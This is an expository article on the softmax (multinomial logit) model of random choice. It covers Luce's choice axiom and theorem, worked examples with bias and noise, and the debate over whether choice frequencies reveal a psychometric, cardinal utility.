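# The softmax (multinomial logit) model of random choice and the reading of its payoff as a psychometric utility

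## How the softmax formula assigns choice probabilities

The softmax model of random choice is a formula for the probability that a person picks each available option. The same person, offered the same options on different occasions, often chooses differently. A shopper may buy one of two yoghurts seven times in ten and the other three times, even though the selection and prices haven't changed. A theory in which people always take the better option cannot explain the three purchases. The softmax model accounts for the variation with a payoff for each option, a bias that the chooser brings to the decision, and a level of noise that depends on how long they have to decide.

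Economists call the case without bias the multinomial logit. It is the standard model in discrete choice analysis, the branch of econometrics that studies choices between separate alternatives. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that it is also used extensively in other fields. The model builds on work by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce from 1959. In *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022) propose an interpretation of the payoff for a chooser who has a bias and limited time. They conclude that choice frequencies reveal, through the payoff, which options a person prefers and how strongly.

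### Menus, odds and the formula

A menu A is the finite set of options available on one occasion. A random choice rule gives, for every menu A and every option a, the probability p(a,A) that the chooser takes a from A. The probabilities within a menu add up to one, and an option outside the menu has probability zero. An analyst can estimate p(a,A) by presenting the same menu many times and recording how often the chooser takes a. When the menu contains only a and b, p(a,A) is shortened to p(a,b).

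The chooser has t seconds to decide, under a limit imposed from outside, for instance by an experimenter's clock. Each deliberation time t has its own random choice rule p_t, and the family of these rules is a random choice process. At t = 0 the chooser has no chance to examine the options.

Odds are often easier to work with than probabilities. The odds for a against b are p_t(a,b)/p_t(b,a), the number of times the chooser takes a for each time they take b. The shopper's odds for the first yoghurt are 7/3, or about 2.33. The log-odds, written ℓ_t(a,b), are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.85. They are zero when the chooser takes both options equally often and positive when they take a more often. Swapping the two options changes only the sign. The probability of choosing a is 73% at log-odds of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3.

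In a softmax process the choice probabilities have the form

p_t(a,A) = exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/λ(t) + α(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b in the menu A. To apply it, take an option's payoff u, divide by the noise λ(t), add the initial bias α, and raise e to the result. That gives the option a positive weight. Its probability is its weight as a share of the total weight of the menu.

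For a pair of options the total cancels, and what remains is a straight line:

ℓ_t(a,b) = (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t) + α(a) − α(b).

In the log odds between two options, the difference in bias α is the intercept, which is the same at every deliberation time. The difference in payoff is multiplied by 1/λ(t), so it has little effect when noise is high and a large effect when noise is low. Only these differences matter, because adding 10 to every option's payoff, or to every option's bias, multiplies all the weights by a common factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If α is the same for all options, it drops out and the formula becomes the multinomial logit.

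Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret u(a) as the true subjective value of option a, which neither the chooser nor the analyst knows beforehand. The bias α(a) represents information that is available immediately, without processing, whether from memory or from a first glance. They describe λ(t) as the cost of processing one unit of information in t seconds. For a shopper choosing food, for example, the price and brand on the front of the package could contribute to α. Origin, preparation method and nutrition facts are on the label, take time to read, and matter only through u. The formula does not depend on these interpretations, and u(a) enters it only as a number divided by the noise λ(t).

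### A worked example

A chooser faces three options with payoffs u(a) = 2, u(b) = 1 and u(c) = 0. The chooser has no bias between a and b, so α(a) = α(b) = 0, but leans towards c, perhaps because it is a familiar brand, with α(c) = ln 3. Since exp(ln 3) = 3, c has three times the weight of a or b before payoffs are counted, even though its payoff is the lowest.

At λ = 1 the weights are e² = 7.39 for a, e = 2.72 for b and 3 for c. They add up to 13.11, and dividing each weight by this total gives choice probabilities of 0.56, 0.21 and 0.23. The same steps at other noise levels give the rest of the table.

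| Noise | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 (no deliberation) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| λ = 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

As noise falls, the probability of a rises throughout and that of c falls throughout. The probability of b rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and then falls to 0.11. With heavy noise, b mostly gains choices from c, whose payoff is lower. Once c is chosen less often, b loses more choices to a than it gains from c. In general, reducing the noise raises an option's probability whenever its payoff is above the menu's average payoff, weighted by the current choice probabilities. At t = 0 that average is 0.6, below b's payoff of 1. At λ = 1 it is 1.33, above b's payoff. The probability of b peaks at λ = 1.82, where a and c are equally likely to be chosen.

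As λ grows without limit, u(a)/λ goes to zero for every option and only the biases are left, so that p_0(a,A) = exp α(a) / Σ_b exp α(b). The first row of the table shows this case. As λ shrinks towards zero, the payoff part of the log-odds between the best option and any worse one grows without limit, while the bias part stays fixed, so the payoff difference eventually outweighs any finite bias. Even if c's initial weight were three million times that of a, instead of three times, the two would be equally likely at λ = 0.13. In the limit, the chooser takes only options with the highest payoff on the menu, as in the standard microeconomic theory of choice, and bias matters only for breaking ties. If c's payoff were also 2, the probabilities with vanishing noise would be 0.25 for a and 0.75 for c.

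The formula allows λ(t) to be any positive number at each deliberation time t after zero. Reading the table from top to bottom as one chooser with more and more time requires the further assumption that λ falls as t grows. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think it natural that λ does so, starting from infinity at t = 0 and tending to zero as the time limit disappears.

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their work, illustrates the three situations with a thought experiment. A person has t seconds to pick one of several QR codes, each a grid of 441 black or white squares, and earns one euro for every black square in the chosen code. With no time to look, the choice depends on which code catches the eye and on what the person already knew, and the money has no effect. With unlimited time, the person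 knows every count and picks the code with the most black squares, which has 248 in the illustration. With limited time, the person might check four random squares in each code and will sometimes pick the wrong one.

### Luce's axioms

We now set time aside and consider a single random choice rule, such as the one behind the row λ = 1. In his 1959 monograph *Individual Choice Behavior*, Luce gave two conditions that the probabilities must satisfy for each option to have the same weight in every menu.

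Positivity requires p(a,b) > 0 for every pair: neither option in a pair is ever certain to lose. The Choice Axiom concerns a menu A and a smaller menu B inside it. Write p(B,A) for the probability that the choice from A falls somewhere in B. Then for every option a in B,

p(a,A) = p(a,B) × p(B,A).

The probability of choosing a from the large menu A equals the probability that the choice from A falls in B times the probability of choosing a from B alone. In the running example at λ = 1, the choice from the full menu is a or b with probability 0.771, and the chooser takes a from {a,b} alone with probability 0.731. The product is 0.56, the entry in the table. Using {a,c} instead gives 0.793 × 0.711, also 0.56. Rearranging the axiom shows that p(a,B) equals the conditional probability of choosing a from A, given that the choice from A falls in B.

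*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), a review of the closely related statistical model for paired comparisons, recounts Luce's argument for the axiom. Luce thought of many decisions as narrowing a large set of options in stages until one remains. For complicated decisions, he expected the result to depend on the categories along the way. For a simple two-stage decision, he argued that the result should not depend on which intermediate set the chooser passes through, and the axiom expresses this condition.

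The axiom has a second form, often easier to test, in which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu:

p(a,A)/p(b,A) = p(a,b)/p(b,a).

Economists often call this independence from irrelevant alternatives. To derive it from the Choice Axiom, let B be the pair {a,b}. The axiom gives p(a,A) = p(a,b) × p(B,A) and p(b,A) = p(b,a) × p(B,A), and dividing the first equation by the second leaves p(a,A)/p(b,A) = p(a,b)/p(b,a). The division is valid because, as *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) points out, the Choice Axiom extends Positivity from pairs to all menus. Some option a in A must have positive probability. For any other option b, p(b,A) = p(b,a) × p({a,b},A), and both factors are positive, so b's probability is too.

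Conversely, the Choice Axiom holds if the odds between any two options are the same in every menu. To show this, let a be an option in the smaller menu B, and let S be the sum of the odds for b against a over all options b in B, with a itself counting as 1. The probabilities in menu B add up to one, so p(a,B) × S = 1. Because the odds are the same in menu A, the options of B together have probability p(a,A) × S = p(B,A) there. Substituting 1/p(a,B) for S in the second equation gives the Choice Axiom.

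A chooser could violate this property. With only a and b available and λ = 1, the odds for a over b are 2.7 to 1. Under softmax, adding c leaves these odds unchanged because c draws from a and b in proportion to their shares. Suppose instead that c takes its 23% entirely from b. The probabilities of a, b and c become 0.73, 0.04 and 0.23, and the odds for a over b rise to about 18 to 1. No assignment of fixed weights can reproduce this change. Real choosers do something like this when a new option closely resembles an existing one.

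### Luce's theorem

Luce's theorem states that a random choice rule satisfies Positivity and the Choice Axiom if and only if there is a number v(a) for each option such that

p(a,A) = exp v(a) / Σ_b exp v(b)

for every menu A and every a in it. The number v(a) is the option's Luce value. The values are unique up to an added constant.

The proof constructs the values from choices between pairs. It fixes any option z as a reference point, sets v(z) = 0, and defines v(a) for every other option a as the log-odds for a against z. Positivity guarantees that these logarithms exist. For any menu A, the proof adds z if it is missing. Because odds do not depend on the menu, the odds against z in this enlarged menu are exp v(a) for a and exp v(b) for b. The odds for a against b are therefore exp(v(a) − v(b)), and they stay the same when z is removed. So the probabilities in A are proportional to exp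 v, and since they add up to one, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the formula.

The values are unique up to an additive constant. If v and v′ both fit the choices, then for any options a and b, v(a) − v(b) and v′(a) − v′(b) both equal the observed log-odds of choosing a over b, so the difference between v′ and v is the same for all options. Conversely, the formula satisfies both conditions because every weight is positive and the odds, exp(v(a) − v(b)), don't depend on the menu.

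In the example at λ = 1, with c as the reference, the construction gives v(a) = 0.90, v(b) = −0.10 and v(c) = 0. Adding ln 3 to each gives 2, 1 and 1.10, which are the values of u/λ + α in the softmax formula.

The theorem needs more data than most researchers have. Its proof compares each option with a reference and then enlarges arbitrary menus, but Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe that datasets typically contain neither all menus nor all pairs. Their own result characterises Luce's rule for whatever collection of menus an analyst has. Horan notes in *Extended Luce Rules* that empirical data, from consumer purchases to trade flows between countries, also almost always include options that nobody chooses. These zeros do not strictly refute Positivity, since an option's probability can be positive but too small to observe. In the running example at λ = 0.1, c has a probability of about six in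 a billion, which no practical experiment would detect. But the analyst can't compute log-odds from a zero. Luce proved another theorem to handle zero probabilities, and Horan shows that much of the later literature on the problem connects to it.

According to a tribute on Decision Science News, Luce proposed the axiom as a simple theory with many surprising consequences, not as the correct theory of choice. He wanted researchers to be able to see which assumption to repair when a consequence failed.

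Applied to a random choice process, Luce's theorem gives a separate set of values v_t for each deliberation time and does not restrict how these sets are related. The softmax formula requires v_t(a) = u(a)/λ(t) + α(a), with the same u and α at all times. In the example, the values of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 1.10 at λ = 2, and 4, 2 and 1.10 at λ = 0.5. Alternative c has the highest value at λ = 2 and the lowest at λ = 0.5, although the payoffs u are the same. In the multinomial logit, which has no bias α, the values at different times are multiples of one another, so this reversal cannot occur.

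### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists represent a person's preferences by a utility function, which gives a higher number to an option the person prefers. A utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. Utilities of 2, 1, 0 and 200, 1, 0 then represent the same preferences, and comparing the sizes of the gaps between the numbers is meaningless. Consumer theory has mostly used ordinal utility since Vilfredo Pareto. A chooser who makes no mistakes can reveal only ordinal utility, because a person who has counted every black square takes the best QR code each time, whether it is ahead by one square or by a hundred.

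A utility u is cardinal if the only changes that preserve what it represents are a new zero and a new unit, that is, replacing u by ku + h with k positive. Temperature works the same way. The Celsius readings 10, 20 and 30 become 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit, and the two steps between readings are equal on both scales.

Replacing u with ku + h and λ with kλ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because each exponent changes only by h/(kλ), which is the same for all options and cancels. Any other change to u or λ alters the probabilities. Squaring the payoffs in the example gives 4, 1 and 0, which keeps their order. Keeping the log-odds of a against b at 1, their value at λ = 1, would then require λ = 3, which would lower the odds of b against c from 0.91 to 0.47. Adjusting the biases cannot correct this, because choices at t = 0 already determine them. A payoff that ranks the options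 correctly can therefore still predict the wrong choice frequencies, because these also depend on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs.

The formula alone does not make u a utility. The values of u might be only coefficients that fit a curve to the observed frequencies, in which case the equal steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 describe only the curve. The steps might instead describe the person, who would then prefer a to b just as strongly as b to c. The frequencies do not immediately settle which reading is right. At λ = 1, the chooser in the example, offered only b and c, takes c about 27 times in a hundred, although b has the higher payoff. Anyone who calls u this person's utility has to explain why b is the option they prefer.

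## What a psychometric utility is

If the payoff u is a psychometric utility, an option the person prefers has a higher value of u. The difference between two options' values also matches how strongly the person prefers one to the other and how easily they can choose between them.

### Three rankings and one function

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from a chooser who has three rankings. The preference ranking places option a above option b when the person prefers a to b. The strength ranking places the pair (a,b) above (c,d) when the person prefers a to b more strongly than c to d. The ease ranking places the pair {a,b} above {c,d} when the person finds it easier to choose between a and b than between c and d. Round brackets mark ordered pairs and curly brackets mark unordered ones, so someone who prefers a to b has (a,b) above (b,a) in the strength ranking, while {a,b} and {b,a} are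 the same pair.

All three rankings allow ties. In each, two items cannot rank above each other, and if x does not rank above y and y does not rank above z, then x does not rank above z.

A function u is a psychometric utility for these rankings if, for all options with a different from b and c different from d,

- a stands above b in preference exactly when u(a) > u(b);
- (a,b) stands above (c,d) in strength exactly when u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d);
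- {a,b} stands above {c,d} in ease exactly when |u(a) − u(b)| > |u(c) − u(d)|.

If the payoffs 2, 1 and 0 in the running example are a psychometric utility, the person prefers a to b exactly as strongly as b to c. The person prefers a to c more strongly than either, and finds that choice the easiest of the three.

The strength ranking determines the other two rankings, preference and ease. A person prefers a to b exactly when (a,b) ranks above (b,a), since u(a) − u(b) exceeds u(b) − u(a) only if u(a) > u(b). Of two choices, the easier is the one in which the preference is stronger. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preference and ease together also determine strength. They keep all three rankings because strength of preference and difficulty of choice are different features of a person's judgement, although hard choices between very unlike options cast doubt on how closely the two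 are related.

### From sensations to choices

To use the definition, an analyst still has to find out the rankings, and can infer them from how often people choose each option. This method comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, a person lifts two weights and judges which is heavier, repeating this many times for many pairs. Since Gustav Fechner's work in 1860, psychologists have built scales of sensation from how often people notice such differences.

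The discrimination principle, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford attributed to George Fullerton and James McKeen Cattell, is the rule for building the scale. Differences that a person notices equally often are equal on the scale of sensation, unless the person always or never notices them. If someone picks out the heavier weight 75% of the time in each of two pairs, the two differences in felt heaviness are equal, even if the weights differ by 4 grams in one pair and 40 in the other.

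The exception at the end matters as much for utility as for weights. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak illustrate this with sums of money in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958). Practically everyone takes six cents over five cents every time, and 5,000 dollars over nothing every time. Without the exception, these equal frequencies would make the extra cent worth as much as the 5,000 dollars, which they call intuitively absurd. Luce's Positivity axiom excludes such cases, so an analyst who relies on it has to choose options between which people don't always make the same choice.

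A second principle, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the psychometric principle, is that easier problems are more likely to draw correct answers than harder ones. When a person compares two weights, the experimenter can check the answer on a balance, but there is no such check for a choice between two yoghurts. When there is no initial bias, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore count the option that the person chooses less often as the error. The error rate for a and b is then the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,a), so it can never exceed one half.

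### What the economists of the 1950s added

Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilizing the consumer*, traces the idea of a consumer whose choices are probabilistic to the 1950s, when Marschak was among those working on it. When a person chose differently on different days, economists at the time could explain this away by calling the deviations errors, saying that the options had changed, or treating every inconsistency as indifference. Davidson and Marschak object to the last explanation because indifference would then turn up almost everywhere, and they build the probabilities into the theory instead.

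Let p(a,b) be the probability of choosing a over b. A function u is a psychometric utility if p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). This is the discrimination principle with options in place of weights. It implies the quadruple condition, which an experimenter can check without knowing u: if p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d). The condition follows because adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides of u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is equivalent to p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).

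Suppose a person chooses a over b 80% of the time and c over d 70% of the time. Then the utility gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. If the person chooses a over c half the time, a and c have equal utility, so b must have lower utility than d. If the person nevertheless chooses b over d 60% of the time, no utility function can match all four frequencies.

The quadruple condition is necessary for a utility function to exist, but not sufficient. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gerard Debreu proved that a utility function exists if the condition holds along with two further assumptions. As Davidson and Marschak report the theorem, the first is a richness assumption: if a person chooses b over a with one probability and c over a with another, then for every probability in between, there is an option the person chooses over a with that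 probability. The second is that p(x,z) depends continuously on p(x,y) and p(y,z). The utility function is then unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Davidson and Marschak prove a similar theorem with a different richness assumption.

They also designed an experiment and published it in 1959. Testing the quadruple condition directly takes four options at a time, so they tested what it implies for three. If a person takes a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they must take a over c with a frequency at least as high as the larger of those two. For three options this property, strong stochastic transitivity, is necessary and sufficient for a utility function to exist. The subjects chose between wagers printed on cards, with nonsense syllables standing for the chance events. Three cards covered every pair among three wagers.

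*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) gives the frequencies a different basis, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit it as an early source for the following reading. The chooser does not know the value of an option but receives a noisy signal of it, V(a) for a and V(b) for b, and takes the option with the higher signal. So p(a,b) is the probability that V(a) is at least V(b). When p(a,b) is greater than p(c,d), the signals favour a over b more often than they favour c over d, so strength of preference here means strength of evidence.

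### The Luce value of an unbiased rule

If a random choice rule satisfies Luce's axioms and has no initial bias, its Luce value v is a psychometric utility for three rankings defined from that rule's choice frequencies. The person prefers a to b if p(a,b) > p(b,a). They prefer a to b more strongly than c to d if p(a,b) > p(c,d). The choice between a and b is easier than the choice between c and d if its error rate is lower.

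The proof needs only Luce's formula for a pair,

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(a) − v(b)))).

The right-hand side rises whenever v(a) − v(b) rises, so a larger gap always means a higher frequency, as the strength condition requires. It equals one half when the gap is zero, so the person takes a more often than b exactly when v(a) > v(b), and the preference condition holds too. The option with the lower value has probability 1 / (1 + exp|v(a) − v(b)|). This error rate falls as the absolute gap grows, which gives the ease condition. Without the bias towards c, the running example at λ = 1 has these figures:

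| Choice | Gap in Luce value | First option chosen | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| b or c | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| a or c | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Any curve that turns the gap into a frequency could replace Luce's, provided it rises everywhere and treats the two options symmetrically. Ryan (2019) calls a model Fechnerian if the probability of choosing one option over another is a non-decreasing function of the difference in utility. The logit formula for pairs is one such model, but the class also includes models whose curves have flat stretches, where a larger gap brings no higher frequency and the strength condition fails.

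Initial bias can make these rankings differ from the payoff ranking. In the running example at λ = 1, b has a weight of 2.72 and c a weight of 3, so a chooser offered only these two takes c 52% of the time. Raw frequencies and the Luce value therefore rank c above b, although b has the higher payoff. To remove the bias, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues compare choices after deliberation with choices at t = 0.

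### Why the scale is unique, and when it is not

Suppose the options are all the mixtures of apple and orange juice, from pure apple, c, to pure orange, a, and that the person prefers a. Let u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1. If the choice frequencies change smoothly with the mixture, there is a mixture m that the person chooses over c exactly as often as they choose a over m. Davidson and Marschak call m a stochastic midpoint. The strength condition makes the utility gaps from c to m and from m to a equal, so u(m) = ½. The same step applied to c and m gives a mixture with utility ¼, and repeating it gives the utilities of mixtures as close together as we like. Because u is continuous, these values determine it for every mixture.

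A psychometric utility is cardinally unique, meaning that once the analyst chooses which two options get the values 0 and 1, the values of all the others are determined. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state this result for continuous psychometric utilities on a connected set of options, which is one that cannot be split into separate pieces, such as the range of juice mixtures.

Three yoghurts do not form a connected set, so the order of the choice frequencies may not determine their utilities. Suppose a person chooses a over b 80% of the time, b over c 60%, and a over c 86%. If u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, the order of these frequencies requires only that b lie between a and c and closer to c, so u(b) can be any number strictly between 0 and ½. Both 0.1 and 0.4 are allowed, although they place b at very different distances from c.

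Luce's formula narrows u(b) down to one number. The odds are 4 to 1 for a over b, 1.5 to 1 for b over c and 6 to 1 for a over c, and the formula fits because 4 × 1.5 = 6. The log-odds are 1.39, 0.41 and 1.79, so on the same scale u(b) is 0.41/1.79, or 0.23. This precision comes from the exact shape of the curve, and an analyst who knew only that choice frequency rises with the utility gap could not recover a single value from three options.

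Even on a rich set of options, the uniqueness holds only for a representation by differences. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call such a utility relatively cardinal. If differences in v represent the strength ranking, then ratios of exp v represent it equally well, because exp v(a)/exp v(b) rises exactly when v(a) − v(b) does. In the example without bias, the values 2, 1, 0 of a, b and c become 7.39, 2.72, 1. The steps from c to b and from b to a are equal on both scales, with a difference of 1 on the first and a ratio of 2.72 on the second. But the claim that the person prefers a to c twice as strongly as a to b holds only on the first scale, and the strength ranking gives no reason to choose that scale over the other. Baccelli and Mongin do not see this as a problem, since a utility can represent an ordering of preference differences even if other scales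 do so too.

### Order, pleasure and other people

An ordinal utility meets only the preference condition. The squared payoffs 4, 1 and 0 fail the other two conditions because they make the gap between a and b three times the gap between b and c, while the unbiased chooser errs 27% of the time on both pairs.

A psychometric utility represents a person's preferences, not how much pleasure an option gives. Many economists before Pareto thought of utility as a feeling of satisfaction. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish that view from the idea that a utility function merely represents preferences. A psychometric utility may represent more about preferences than their order, but its numbers stand for comparisons the person makes. Someone who chooses one brand of salt over another 95% of the time may get no noticeable pleasure from either.

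Psychometric utilities also cannot be compared between people. Each person's scale has its own zero and unit, and people's choices don't determine how one person's unit converts to another's. A person whose payoffs and noise are both ten times another's chooses with the same probabilities. If one person takes a over b 73% of the time and another does so 95% of the time, the second may care more about the difference or may see it more clearly.

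### Do choice frequencies show strength of preference?

Economists have traditionally been ordinalists. Baccelli and Mongin break ordinalism into three claims: utility only represents preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices reveal only that ranking. On the psychometric reading, the first claim holds and the other two do not.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make their case with the QR codes that pay one euro for each black square. Choices made with no time or with unlimited time don't show how strongly a person prefers one code to another. With limited time, a person who checks four random squares in each code makes mistakes, but fewer when the payoff gap is wider. If they pick the code with more black squares in the sample and toss a coin when the samples tie, they choose a code with 248 black squares over one with 242 about 51.5% of the time, 242 over 229 about 53.2% of the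 time, and 248 over 229 about 54.7% of the time. These frequencies increase with the payoff gaps, which are 6, 13 and 19 euros.

Choice frequencies reflect how easily a person can tell the options apart, and they reflect strength of preference only when the evidence grows with what is at stake. In the example, suppose the code with 248 squares now pays 1,000 euros and the other codes pay the same as before. A person who samples four squares and picks the blacker sample makes the same mistakes. They still take 248 over 242 less reliably than 242 over 229, even though the first choice is now worth 758 euros and the second 13. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that equating how easily people can tell options apart with how strongly they prefer one is a key assumption of their approach.

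Baccelli and Mongin object that the differences in a utility representation mean only what the axioms behind it mean. In their view, the axioms of stochastic choice concern choice frequencies and not strength of preference, so strength is only an interpretation of the result. They add that the theory of stochastic choice was developed to describe people who either have no settled preferences or make errors in acting on the ones they have, and they find it very strange to credit such people with an ordering of preference differences. This second argument has little force against the QR code example, where the person knows exactly what they want and lacks only information, but it has more for someone with no settled taste in yoghurt.

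The statistician Leonard Savage gave Luce an example that strengthens the objection. A boy wavers over two choices, slightly preferring a pony to an ordinary bicycle and a better bicycle to the pony. Offered the two bicycles, he takes the better one without hesitation. Under Luce's formula, the log-odds of the first two choices add to give the log-odds of the third. If each slight preference means 52%, he should take the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 54% of the time.

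The three options alone are compatible with a psychometric utility, since the values 0, 1 and 2 put the gaps in the right order, but a fourth option rules it out. This is a better pony that he always chooses over the first, though he wavers between it and either bicycle. If the better bicycle is worth at least as much as the better pony, its gap to the first pony is at least as wide as the gap between the ponies, yet he wavers between the better bicycle and the first pony and never between the ponies. If the better pony is worth more, its gap to the ordinary bicycle is wider than the gap between the bicycles, yet he wavers between the better pony and the ordinary bicycle and never between the bicycles. Baccelli and Mongin report that Luce and Patrick Suppes, after a long discussion in 1965, could not fully accommodate Savage's objection.

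Baccelli and Mongin think choices can reveal strength of preference in another way, which Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955. Someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can either trade the toaster for a waffle iron or trade the waxer for a blender. The person compares the two improvements directly, so the trade they pick shows which one they value more. An experimenter could compare such trades with choice frequencies for the same goods. If the two agreed, the psychometric reading would have support that does not depend on its own definition.

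Existing experiments bear on the question less directly. In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) reanalysed a study that recorded people's brain activity while they looked at 20 consumer goods one at a time, and later had them choose between every pair twice. People switched their choice in 9.3% of the repeated pairs. They chose the good with the higher recorded activity 56% of the time overall, and 83% of the time for the pairs furthest apart in the activity ranking. Webb and colleagues found that the size of the activity difference helped to predict choices, as one would expect if choice frequencies track gaps in value, although the brain measurements were very noisy.

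Other evidence suggests the opposite. Webb and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which people made the same choices between lotteries several times. Most people switched at least sometimes, but the difference in estimated expected utility between two lotteries was not significantly related to how likely they were to switch. One explanation comes from random preference models, in which a person's tastes vary from occasion to occasion and the person follows their current taste without error. Someone who badly wants soup on cold days and badly wants salad on warm ones will order soup 60% of the time if 60% of days are cold. Someone who barely cares but slightly favours soup can also order it 60% of the time, but the 60% indicates a weak preference only for this second person.

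## Initial bias and the argument that the payoff measures preference

To infer a biased chooser's preferences from their choices, an analyst has to remove the initial bias α from the log-odds. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues do this by comparing those choices with choices at t = 0, which is valid only if the choices at t = 0 reflect only the bias.

### Choosing with no time to look

Because the payoff has no effect at t = 0, the difference in bias α(a) − α(b) equals ℓ_0(a,b), the log-odds of a choice made without looking.

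Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give the example of a trader who has to pick an investment immediately, without looking at the terminal, and so can rely only on memories of earlier deals. A shopper who has to choose immediately relies on habit or on the front of the package, where the brand is also a reminder of earlier purchases. If neither option has an advantage of this kind, so that p_0(a,b) = ½, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the two options a priori homogeneous.

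They suggest that the payoff u reflects every attribute, including the ones people notice at once. *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices* describes the evidence on whether those attributes act first as mixed. In an experiment by Hare and colleagues, people wanted healthy foods more when asked to consider healthiness. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the effect was especially strong in fast decisions, as one would expect if people consider the most salient attribute first. A later study by Sullivan and Huettel did not support this. An analyst therefore can't work out α by looking at the package, and has to observe choices people make with no time to examine it.

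### Why raw frequencies mislead

In the running example, a has a payoff of 2 and c a payoff of 0, but the chooser is initially biased towards c. At t = 0, when offered only these two, the chooser picks a in 25% of choices. At λ = 2 the log-odds for a against c are 2/2 − ln 3 = −0.10, so the chooser picks a in 47.5% of choices and c in 52.5%.

At λ = 2, c's slight lead is left over from the initial bias. Deliberation has nearly doubled option a's share, and at λ = 1 the chooser takes option a 71% of the time. An analyst who sees only the choices at λ = 2 would wrongly conclude that this person slightly prefers c.

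Error rates are also misleading. Between a and c, choosing c is the error because it has the lower payoff, and the error rate at λ = 2 is 52.5%. Without bias, it could never exceed 50%. The error rate between a and b is only 38%, which makes that choice look easier, although the payoff gap between a and c is twice as large.

### The weight of evidence

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues rely on what they call the measurement principle: considering evidence changes a person's behaviour, and the change represents the amount of evidence the person has processed. They measure the change in odds. In the example, the odds for a against c rise from 0.33 at t = 0 to 0.91 at λ = 2, a factor of 2.72. The logarithm of this factor is the weight of evidence,

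w_t(a,b) = ℓ_t(a,b) − ℓ_0(a,b).

For a against c it is 1. Multiplying prior odds by a factor that represents the evidence is also how Bayes' rule works.

| Choice | First option chosen at t = 0 | First option chosen at λ = 2 | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 50.0% | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| b or c | 25.0% | 35.5% | 0.5 |
| a or c | 25.0% | 47.5% | 1.0 |

The weights of evidence at a deliberation time t reveal three relations to the analyst:

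- the person prefers a to b if w_t(a,b) > 0, which means that p_t(a,b) is greater than p_0(a,b);
- the person prefers a to b more strongly than c to d if w_t(a,b) > w_t(c,d);
- the choice between a and b is easier than the choice between c and d if |w_t(a,b)| > |w_t(c,d)|.

Deliberation shows a preference for a if it raises a's share, even if that share stays below one half. Luce observed in 1957 that the sign of w_t gives the order of preference and its value gives the strength. Georg Rasch called the absolute value the degree of easiness of a decision. Among pairs with the same initial log-odds, a greater degree of easiness means a lower error rate, as the psychometric principle requires. When the options are a priori homogeneous, ℓ_0 is zero, the weight of evidence equals the log-odds, and the three relations are those for an unbiased chooser.

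### The proof

If a person's choices follow the softmax formula, the payoff u is a psychometric utility for these three relations. The log-odds at time t are the payoff gap divided by the noise, plus the bias gap α(a) − α(b), and at t = 0 they are the bias gap alone. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the bias, which leaves

w_t(a,b) = (u(a) − u(b))/λ(t).

At a given deadline t, λ(t) is the same positive number for every pair, so w_t(a,b) is positive exactly when u(a) > u(b). It exceeds w_t(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) exceeds u(c) − u(d), and |w_t(a,b)| exceeds |w_t(c,d)| exactly when |u(a) − u(b)| exceeds |u(c) − u(d)|. These are the three conditions that define a psychometric utility. None of them depends on the value of λ(t), so the same u works for all deadlines. In the table, λ is 2, so each weight is half the payoff gap.

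The proof is short because the formula and the definitions already contain most of the argument. To conclude that u measures what the person prefers, and how strongly, one has to accept four premises:

1. Choices at t = 0 show the bias and nothing else.
2. The change in log-odds measures the evidence that the person has processed.
3. Stronger evidence for a over b means a stronger preference for a over b.
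4. The bias stays the same while the person deliberates.

Within the formula, choices at t = 0 show only the bias because λ(0) is infinite by convention. Whether an experimenter can observe such choices and whether the bias stays constant are empirical questions. Measuring evidence by log-odds and equating evidence with preference are definitions, so choice data cannot refute them directly, but the definitions may fit badly with what people mean by evidence or preference.

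### The fastest possible choice

Nobody can choose in zero seconds, since even the trader who answers at once needs a moment to retrieve a memory. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this delay latency and write it ε. Their p_0 therefore describes choice after ε seconds, and p_t describes choice after ε + t seconds. Latency may be longer for larger menus. They consider it safe to assume that ε is under a second, so ignoring it matters little when the shortest deadline is much longer than that. They leave open what people do when a deadline is shorter than ε.
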